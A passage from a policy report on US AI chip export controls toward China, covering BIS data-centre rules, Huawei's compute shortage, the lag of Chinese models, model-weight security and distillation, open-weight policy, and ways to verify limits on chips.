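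BIS also says that some of this renting was already illegal. It reads the 2023 rule as requiring a licence if a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 percent of a data centre's computing power. It asks companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review objects that BIS is in effect applying a prohibition retroactively, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deals contestable.

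The rule's text calls it "a logical extension of existing controls", and BIS says its purpose is to stop companies from circumventing those controls. Extending the controls is reasonable policy, since a Chinese developer can train the same model on a rented chip as on one it owns. That argument is a weaker reason for penalising past deals, because BIS itself had advised companies that selling computing power was not an export.

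BIS will also have much more work. It must review licences for five more countries, deal with existing data centres within 90 days and read monthly reports on American companies' chips. The rule abolishes a programme under which BIS could approve data-centre operators in advance, so it will have to make more decisions one at a time. If BIS lacks the staff, honest buyers will wait longer for chips and false records will go unchecked.

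The government's rule makes suppliers and data centres do the first round of checks and presumes the worst if they fail. That saves officials much work, but they still have to check that the records are true. Random visits like those in Belfield's scheme could help a small staff do so, provided the host government lets the inspectors in.

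## Whether withholding chips slows a rival

Controls that keep chips out of China don't necessarily leave its models far behind, and they may lead it to build a stronger chip industry than it otherwise would. There is good evidence that China is short of compute. It is less clear how much the shortage has weakened Chinese models, and even less clear how much the controls have sped up China's chipmaking.

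### China's shortage of compute

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Within the estimate's error range, the figure is at most 6 percent.

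Imports could change this quickly. By May 2026, the US government had approved 880,000 chips for China. If they had all arrived, they would have roughly matched Huawei's output for the year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, performs about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. That puts Huawei about four years behind. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's best chips doubles every 1.43 years, so a chip four years behind should be about seven times slower than Nvidia's best. Epoch AI finds almost the same ratio between the Ascend 950 and Nvidia's B300 on 4-bit numbers.

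Huawei's chips are more competitive with Nvidia's at running models than at training them. If Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth matters more for running models because the chip spends much of its time reading weights from memory while the model writes an answer.

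Memory also limits Huawei's production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processor dies, would soon have enough capacity, but high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is still scarce. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese HBM. Half of the total will use slower memory, and the rest foreign HBM that Chinese firms smuggled or stockpiled before the American controls of December 2024. The stockpile should run out this year.

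Huawei would fall much further behind if it could use only Chinese HBM. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total computing power would be nearly 200 times Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to fall to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese memory makers expand, and its lead in computing power per gigabyte to rise to 9 times as its chips improve. Nvidia would then still have about 100 times as much computing power. China could therefore solve most of its memory problem and remain far behind because its processors are weaker.

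Satellite images show the same shortage. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They measured the cooling equipment on the roofs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. This is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

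The error range for Horinger's computing power runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye looked for bigger Chinese sites and found two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, though a secret site could be larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, after adding two more buildings.

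Chips limit China's computing power more than electricity does. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as those used in China, so a Chinese data centre would get only 40 percent as much computing power from the same power supply. China has plenty of energy to run more data centres, but not enough chips to fill them.

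China trails the United States by less in its total stock of compute than in production. According to the UN panel, the United States has about five times as much compute as China in large known clusters, whereas Nvidia produces about 25 times as much as Huawei. China still has smuggled chips and chips it bought before the rules tightened, and many of Huawei's own chips contain dies and memory from abroad. As all these chips age, the gap in stock should widen towards the gap in production unless imports resume.

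### How far Chinese models lag

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors but level with China in AI models. Most measurements put China some months behind in models, but the G7 group's lead there is still smaller than its lead in semiconductors.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a public closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. By this method the lag grows by a day every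 day until someone publishes a better open model, so a single figure depends a good deal on the date.

The measure also leaves out closed Chinese models and anything that American companies have not released. Other comparisons show China further behind. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article adds that recent Chinese models have fallen short of expectations, especially in fields such as cybersecurity. A model may be close to the leaders on general tests but further behind on the skills that worry governments most.

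It is uncertain whether the gap is closing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a fall in the American performance advantage from nine to two percent in 13 months, and concludes that such leads do not last. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, measured by the length of tasks they can complete. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates had held, open models would have caught up in about 11 months. However, Tom's Hardware reported in December that the lag could grow to nine months.

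Part of the disagreement comes from the tests used to compare models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that each benchmark suits only the models of a particular era, so one set of tests cannot compare models across several years. Once the leaders score nearly full marks, a follower may come within two percent of them only because the test has become too easy, even if it is still far behind on harder work.

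In Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Amazon designs its own chips and can buy Nvidia's freely, so even a six-month lag does not prove that a developer lacks chips.

### Why a large compute gap can leave a small model gap

A follower does not need as much compute as the leader did, because methods improve in the meantime. Suppose the leader uses *G* times as much compute for a training run as the follower can afford, and better methods divide the compute needed for the same ability by *a* each year. The follower can match the model after *t* years, when

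*aᵗ* = *G*, or *t* = ln *G* / ln *a*.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale and estimates that *a* is about 6. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests 60 for developers who are catching up. A critic replied that the high figure came mostly from models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Inefficient models are easy to match with less compute, so 60 is probably too high as a general rate. The table gives the delay at both rates.

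| Leader's advantage in compute for one run | Delay if needs fall sixfold a year | Delay if needs fall 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9 months | 4 months |
| 14 times, as between Colossus 2 and Horinger | 18 months | 8 months |
| 25 times, as between Nvidia's and Huawei's output | 22 months | 9 months |

If the follower's disadvantage grows about sixfold, from 4 times to 25 times, its delay slightly more than doubles. The calculation assumes that the follower learns each new method as soon as it appears, so it underestimates the delay when companies keep their methods secret.

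Most of these delays are still longer than the observed three to seven months. Chinese developers can put a large share of their chips into one training run, so their disadvantage in that run may be much smaller than China's overall disadvantage. They also rent chips abroad and learn from American models' outputs.

Training runs are also smaller than many outsiders thought. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an account of the company's progress. He says that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

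Horinger's chips could complete a run of that size in about five weeks at the sustained speed used earlier for the H100. Huawei's less mature software would probably slow them, but even at half the speed the run would take only ten weeks. A data centre with 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity is therefore big enough to train many frontier models, if its owner knows how to train them.

The word "most" allows for larger runs. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure includes the training that follows the first, text-predicting stage. In a reply, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov says that Anthropic's largest models probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that OpenAI's may have as well. Based on Fithian's estimate of its chips and training time, GPT-6 Astra took at least about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and several times more if the chips were newer than the H100. Horinger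 would need at least six months for a run of that size.

OpenAI's older models also show how much ability can come from the later stages of training. Kaplan compared several models' skill at predicting text with their scores on a broad index of capabilities, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures. GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at prediction, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5, a larger model, predicted text better than either but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successful attempts, made more difference here than better text prediction. It also requires chips, but a developer with few chips can gain a lot by using them well.

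### What the missing chips would have done

A final training run is a small part of what a leading company does with its chips. If OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents of 2025 ran for a year at the same sustained speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. The half that went to research and training would be enough for a hundred runs of 10²⁶ operations.

Much of this work consists of experiments, many of which fail. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress to better algorithms, but lists compute for experiments as one source of them. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Someone has to run the failed experiments before anyone can copy the successful one, so a shortage of chips makes it harder to lead than to follow. This fits China's position fairly well, but so do other explanations.

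The shortage matters more directly once a model is finished. A country with a fourteenth of the computing power can run about a fourteenth as many copies of the same model. It may have to limit access, charge more or use smaller models, none of which affects its best model's test scores. Controls could therefore slow the use of AI across China's economy and armed forces more than they slow improvements to its best model.

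This effect may grow as AI systems take over research. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even without much larger training runs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A laboratory would then need chips to run its AI researchers as well as their experiments, and one with 25 times as many chips could run 25 times as many AI researchers. The leader might also develop new methods too fast for a follower to copy. Compute could then matter more than it does now, even though algorithms account for most recent progress.

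The clearest sign that access to chips affects Chinese developers' schedules came in the weeks after the November rule on data centres. Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases because it has fewer advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of unused computing capacity in the region. Chinese customers had evidently been using some of that capacity and could not replace it at once. But a delay at one company over a few weeks does not show how a lasting shortage would affect the country's models.

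### China's move to its own chips

DeepSeek, whose low-cost models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, has had difficulty replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's but is still trying. When it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. It is now moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to CANN, Huawei's equivalent. It also plans a large Ascend order for a data centre of about one gigawatt in Inner Mongolia, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

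That site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. If it had as much computing power per megawatt as Horinger has now, it would provide up to about 480,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Colossus 2 already has. With newer Ascend chips, it might provide more.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes other companies also adopting Chinese chips, first to run models and then to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and technology company, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, at least one company has got past the problem with Chinese chips that stopped R2.

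Sales are moving the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a forecast that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. Bernstein analysts expected Nvidia's share to fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming years.

American and Chinese rules held back sales of Nvidia's H200 in China. Washington required Chinese customers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware mainly for their operations abroad, so a company that obeyed both would have had little use for the chip. Sellers had asked for licences to send China 3.4 million chips, which suggests that many Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips despite the weak sales.

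Beijing's policy also helps Huawei directly. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report that regulators have told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic chips. Huawei would probably have gained some of its customers this way even without US export controls.

American Affairs (2026) makes the stronger case that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking. Chinese companies responded by working with ministries and local governments to improve the whole industry faster, and Beijing made domestic production of chipmaking equipment its top industrial priority. Epoch AI describes a similar effect in software. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips find faults in Huawei's CANN software, and Huawei's fixes make its chips more useful to later developers.

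Both accounts are plausible, but we can't tell from either how much sooner China will have good chips. So far, the substitution is clearer in Chinese companies' purchases than in what Chinese factories can make. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030, and even an optimistic expansion of Chinese memory production would bring Huawei's 2030 output to only 12–18 percent of Nvidia's 2028 output.

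### When strict and loose controls both fail

A partial ban can work better than a full one, because withholding chips risks speeding up a rival's own industry. Suppose China can use 10 units of chips a year for five years, all of them foreign at first. At a cost equal to 12 units, China can build an industry that takes a year to set up and then makes whatever chips the country lacks. Washington chooses how many units to sell each year and wants to keep China's five-year total as low as possible.

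If Washington sells China no chips, a Chinese chip industry will supply 10 units in each of the last four years. Those 40 units are worth far more than the industry costs, so China builds it. If Washington sells 7 units a year, the industry would add only 3 a year, or 12 in all, and China has no reason to build it. In the middle column of results, China would build the industry for other reasons, such as national security. In the last column, the industry takes four years to set up.

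| Foreign units sold each year | Total if China builds only when it pays | Total if China builds anyway | Total if building takes four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 45 | 45 | 25 |
| 7 | 35 | 47 | 35 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If China builds a domestic chip industry only if doing so is profitable, a full ban fails because it leads China to build one, and free sales fail because they supply all the chips China wants. Selling 7 units leaves China with the fewest chips. Selling 5 is worse than selling none, because China still builds its own industry and gets the foreign chips as well.

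This is a version of Huang's case for selling, and its assumptions look doubtful for China. Beijing already treats domestic chips as a security matter, so the third column, where every sale simply adds to China's compute, may be closer to the truth. The best Chinese substitutes are also years away, which favours a strict ban, as in the last column.

A further weakness of the partial ban is that China will hold back from building its own chips only if it expects the sales to continue. After the changes in US policy on the H800, the H20 and the H200, a Chinese planner would have little reason to expect that. The sales could therefore help China now without discouraging it from replacing American chips.

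### China without the controls

Nobody knows what China's AI would look like if the United States had never restricted chips. Chinese companies would almost certainly have bought more Nvidia chips, and some would have trained larger models or served more users. They might also have put less effort into efficient methods. The Chinese government had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal well before 2022, but without the controls Chinese companies would have had less reason to accept slower domestic chips.

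The size of today's gap doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because Huawei was behind Nvidia before the controls and American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones on data centres anyway. A small gap between American and Chinese models doesn't prove that the controls failed either, because China might have drawn level or taken the lead without them.

Even a good estimate of the delay would not show whether it was long enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and got no clear answer. If the controls added three months to the American lead, that could allow an extra round of safety tests but not Amodei's few years of more careful development.

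The next year should bring better evidence, because Huawei is running out of foreign memory chips just as the November rule cuts off access to rented chips. The gap between Chinese and American developers could widen in 2027 merely because the Americans speed up, so it is more useful to compare Chinese developers with others that trail the leaders. If Chinese developers fall further behind while Amazon, which has unrestricted access to chips, keeps pace with the leaders, the controls are more likely to be the cause than if both fall behind.

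## Whether control of chips extends to model weights

A country that can't buy enough chips to train a frontier model may still obtain one that someone else has trained. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model is a one-terabyte file, or 8 × 10¹² bits, which a link carrying 10¹⁰ bits a second can send in about 13 minutes. An H100 takes months to make, crosses borders as cargo and draws about 1.4 kilowatts when running, so officials have several chances to notice it. American export law also covers software and technical data, which can travel by network, but the United States has written only one general rule for model weights.

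### The licence requirement of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Department's list of controlled items. The rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). The preamble, in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), justifies the controls on the grounds that advanced models could serve foreign armies and spies, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, strengthen cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance.

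Entry 4E091 covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, counting any training after the first stage. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS chose computing power as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. It has since become a worse proxy. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the entry would not have covered them, including some that advanced the frontier. It would have covered GPT-6 Astra, if Fithian's estimate of its training is right.

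According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, companies would have needed a licence to send covered weights to any country. Officials would have presumed approval for close allies and refusal for everyone else. An exception would have let companies based in allied countries keep weights at secure sites elsewhere, but not in China or other states under American arms embargoes.

Open-weight models were exempt because American export law does not apply to published technology. The threshold above which closed models needed a licence also rose with the number of operations used to train the largest published model. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an American company could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence. That makes sense if the two models are equally good, since anyone could download the open one instead. But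 the rule was based on operations rather than ability, so a closed model could still have needed a licence after an open model trained with fewer operations had matched it.

In law, at least, the rule would have extended control of chips to the weights of covered models trained on them, even abroad. It treated a data centre full of controlled chips as a factory and the weights as its product, so the foreign direct product rule applied to them. If a Swiss company had trained a covered model in Zurich on Nvidia chips, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Brazil, and officials would have refused it by default. Fine-tuning or compressing the weights after training would not have changed this.

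BIS (2025) also set security conditions for storing weights abroad. Companies had to keep them on dedicated devices and limit how fast each interface could send out data. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the company had to restrict that interface to a few reviewed functions. Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months would require only about 63,000 bytes a second, which is slower than a video call.

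The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These complaints are mostly about the chip quotas. The announcement gave no separate reason for dropping the control on weights, which seems to have been dropped only because it was part of the same rule. The Vanguard USA reports that the November 2026 rule deleted 4E091 and its foreign reach, and noted that the earlier rule "has never been enforced", so nobody knows how well licences for weights would have worked.

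No general control has replaced it. The November rule affects models indirectly, because its limit on computing power for Chinese companies also counts chips that a third company uses to provide them with models, according to Holland & Knight. Otherwise Washington has acted case by case. On 12 June 2026 it used an export control order to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models. Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users, and two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Anthropic could turn the models off and on again because it had never released the weights, which shows how much easier it is to control access than possession.

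### Theft and the five security levels

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of training without needing the chips used to train it. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips, whereas eight H200s can hold a trillion-weight model. The thief could also run the model without the developer's safeguards on the commercial version, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out. Poor security at American companies can therefore undo part of what chip controls achieve.

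*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) defines the five levels usually used to rate the security of model weights. Each level describes the attackers that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
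| 4 | The most capable state agencies, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The same agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

The top security level, SL5, is very demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at level 3. Anthropic had admitted in August that its measures would not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.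 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports both statements. OpenAI replied that model security was a top priority and that it used several layers of protection.

Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had yet reached level 3, so progress has been slow while models have become much more valuable to steal. The delay does not seem mainly technical. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for reaching that level and estimates that a developer could put them in place in six to twelve months. Even at level 3, the weights would still be exposed to a capable state.

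Rosen says that stricter security would slow research, because companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what their own staff can see. A company that did this alone would fall behind its rivals. A legal requirement on all of them would remove that disadvantage, at least among American companies, and Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks they should "be required to do a lot more". Export law is an awkward way to impose such a requirement. The storage conditions of January 2025 were aimed at data centres abroad, but an American company's best weights may never leave the country unless someone steals them.

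### Distillation

A developer can also copy much of a model's ability without holding its weights. In distillation, the developer asks a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. This saves computing power because the weaker model learns from finished solutions instead of having to find them through many failed attempts.

Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 1,000 word fragments each, a billion fragments in all. As plain text they take up about four gigabytes, which the link in the earlier example carries in three seconds. OpenAI charged $30 per million fragments of output from GPT-5.5 in mid-2026, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), so the answers would cost $30,000. With the usual rule of thumb, training a trillion-weight model on them takes

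6 × 10¹² × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²¹ operations,

or about four hours on a thousand H100s. A campaign a hundred times larger would cost $3 million and take the same chips 17 days. The developer must already have a fairly good model to start from, and training that first model may take far more chips. Distillation saves most on the later stages of training.

Amodei argues that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would ordinarily allow, and so partly evade the chip controls. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it or ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. The lag measured in 2026 is consistent with this, but efficient methods and rented chips could also produce a lag of that size, so it does not show how much distillation contributes.

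He wants a ban on "industrial-scale distillation operations". A licence requirement for weights would not have banned them, because a distiller takes only the text a model produces, and BIS's conditions for approved data-centre operators explicitly did not restrict access over a network. The November rule does not help much either, because it excludes data centres in the United States and so would not stop a Chinese company from querying a model that runs in Texas.

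Developers would have to do most of the enforcing of a ban on distillation, since they can see every question sent to their models. But a single question from a distiller looks much like one from a student or a software firm, and a careful distiller could spread its questions over many accounts. Developers could make distillation slower and more expensive by checking customers' identities and looking for unusually large numbers of questions, but they probably couldn't stop it while selling the public access to their models.

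### Two views of open weights

A developer who publishes weights gives them to everyone at once and cannot take them back. The case for caution rests on that permanence, since a developer who waits can still publish later. If testers discover a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can correct the next version but not the copies already downloaded. Safeguards also do not hold once users can retrain a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten specially written examples, costing under 20 cents, compromised a model's safety training.

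This is an argument against publishing some models, and few people in the industry extend it to all of them. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others signed a letter supporting open-weight models in July 2026, and OpenAI joined them later. Anthropic did not, but Amodei said his company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worries about powerful models that could help with cyberattacks or biological attacks.

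Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restricting open models makes people less safe. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and only 30 have public cloud sites with AI chips. If their companies and ministries lost access to open models, they would turn to unauthorised tools, foreign clouds or suppliers outside Western rules, where regulators can see less. Gomes adds that closed models have the same weakness, because the experiment with ten examples also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's retraining service.

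The evidence for the first claim is indirect because it concerns limits on chips and office software, not weights. It includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These cases make it plausible that people would also evade limits on weights, but they don't show how much evasion to expect. The point about closed models is correct but incomplete. OpenAI can inspect a retraining request and close the account, but nobody can do that once the weights are on someone else's computer.

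Gomes would build the rules into the hardware instead. New AI chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered installations, and check in with an authority periodically. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some capability but keep running. Everyone could then have the weights, and regulators would know where the largest uses were.

Tying a model to registered installations still leaves two difficulties. The model is no longer open in the usual sense, and if its weights circulate freely, someone can load them onto a chip without the controls. Any AI chip sold so far could be used this way, as could many ordinary computers for the smaller models. Gomes accepts that coverage would be partial for years and compares the change to the phasing out of leaded petrol, which also took time. A few old cars hardly affect a city's air, so the comparison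 works for total computing power, but it fails for a single attack, which could require only a few old chips.

An American restriction on releasing weights would also not cover the most capable open-weight model at present. By Raschka's measure, the best one in early December 2026 was Chinese. If the United States had forbidden its companies to publish weights, that model would still have been the most capable one available for download, and more of its users would have had no American alternative. Only a limit that Chinese developers also observed could make the best open model less capable.

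### American limits on Chinese models

The US government can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so American debate has mostly been about who may use them. R&D World reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would bar federal agencies from using models tied to foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department and the Navy had already blocked DeepSeek on government devices, and New York, Texas and other states had also restricted it. In May 2025, BIS warned about the possible consequences of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese models.

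These measures protect government data and reduce reliance on a rival's software. They do not slow the spread of Chinese models among private users, who have a strong financial reason to choose them. In mid-2026, DeepSeek charged about $0.87 per million output tokens for its V4-Pro, roughly one thirty-fifth of OpenAI's price for GPT-5.5. A general ban would deny that saving to American companies but not to their foreign competitors, and it would be hard to enforce because anyone can copy and rename a model's files.

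Trump's order of 2 June is instead based on what a model can do. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to models with strong hacking abilities for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The cheaper open models fell below the order's threshold at the time. A later Chinese model may well exceed it, but a Chinese developer has little reason to take part.

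### What chips still limit after release

Anyone who has a model's weights still needs computing power to run it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that once weights are free, running the model becomes the main continuing cost. The computing power needed depends on the number of users and the model's design. A model performs roughly two operations per weight in use for each word fragment it writes, and many recent models use only some of their weights at a time. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights, or 5.5 percent.

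The table gives estimates of how many H100s a trillion-weight model would need for three uses, assuming the chips sustain the speed used in the earlier examples. Real systems need more, because chips rarely reach that speed when a model is generating answers.

| Use | H100s if the model uses all its weights | H100s if it uses 5.5 percent at a time |
|---|---|---|
| A small group asks 100 long questions a day | 13 | 13 |
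| 10,000 copies of an AI agent work without a break, each writing 50 fragments a second | 2,500 | 140 |
| 100 million people each receive 10,000 fragments a day | 58,000 | 3,200 |

In the first row, memory sets the minimum number of chips, and they would be busy for only a few minutes a day. No export control can reliably keep 13 chips from a determined group, which could also rent them for an afternoon. That number is also well below the November rule's limit of 757. If a published model can help a small group do great harm, protection has to come from testing before release or defences against the attack itself.

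Chip controls matter more for the other two rows. A government that stole or downloaded a model would need thousands of chips to use it across its armed forces or economy, and would have to take them from other uses. In a country with as many chips as China, this would mean fewer users or slower service, but the army could still have the model. In a poorer state without a large data centre, the need for chips could rule out national use.

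This limit weakens over time for any given level of ability. Gomes cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, while hardware costs fell by about 30 percent a year. Cheaper hardware alone would only have halved the price over those 23 months. Most of the rest of the drop presumably came from smaller models and better software, which let the same chips do far more. A supplier state that relies on chip controls to limit the use of a published model's abilities therefore has the most influence soon after release, before others reproduce those abilities in a model small enough to run almost anywhere.

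## Whether a limit on chips could be verified

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier training, each would want proof that the other was complying. Suppose they banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At the sustained speed used earlier, a run of that size takes 69 million H100-hours, and that much hardware is hard to hide for that long. A verifier would therefore start by looking for chips, and would have to establish how many AI chips exist, where they are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone is secretly making more.

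No single method can answer all of this. The readiness column in the table is based mainly on two reviews. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) covers checks that could begin within about a year, chiefly to enforce export controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative, and also considers treaties.

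| Method | What it reveals | Secrets it may expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production records from factories | How many chips left the plant, and who bought them | Customers' orders and the factory's yield | Needs cooperation more than new technology |
| Registry with a chain of custody | Who is responsible for each chip | Each company's total computing power | Shipping papers exist, but a full registry does not |
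| Satellite images and power data | Large sites | How busy a site is | Usable now for large sites |
| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are there and working | Layout, equipment and perhaps the work itself | Usable now |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a working chip is | Little beyond that | Prototypes and early products |
| Records of computation | Whether declared work accounts for what the chips did | Code, data and weights, unless the method hides them | Mostly needs years of research |

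### Counting chips at the factory

Factory managers record how many wafers they process, how many chips on each wafer work and who buys them. Inspectors can compare these records with those of other firms in the supply chain. For example, each H200 chip carries six stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If memory makers reported delivering 6.6 million stacks for H200s and the packaging plant reported a million finished chips, 600,000 stacks would be left over, enough for another 100,000 chips. The plant might have scrapped them, but inspectors could ask to see the scrap.

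This works best for TSMC's chips, which depend on memory from three companies outside China. A joint limit would also need honest records from Huawei's suppliers. If a tenth of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, or 88,000 H100-equivalents, were missing from the records, those chips could complete the forbidden run in about 33 days. Inspectors stationed in Chinese factories would make such an omission much harder. They would also learn the factories' yields, which would greatly help American officials design export controls, so Beijing would probably want inspectors from a neutral agency.

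A secret factory is, as explained earlier, a more remote danger.

### A registry and a sample of 300

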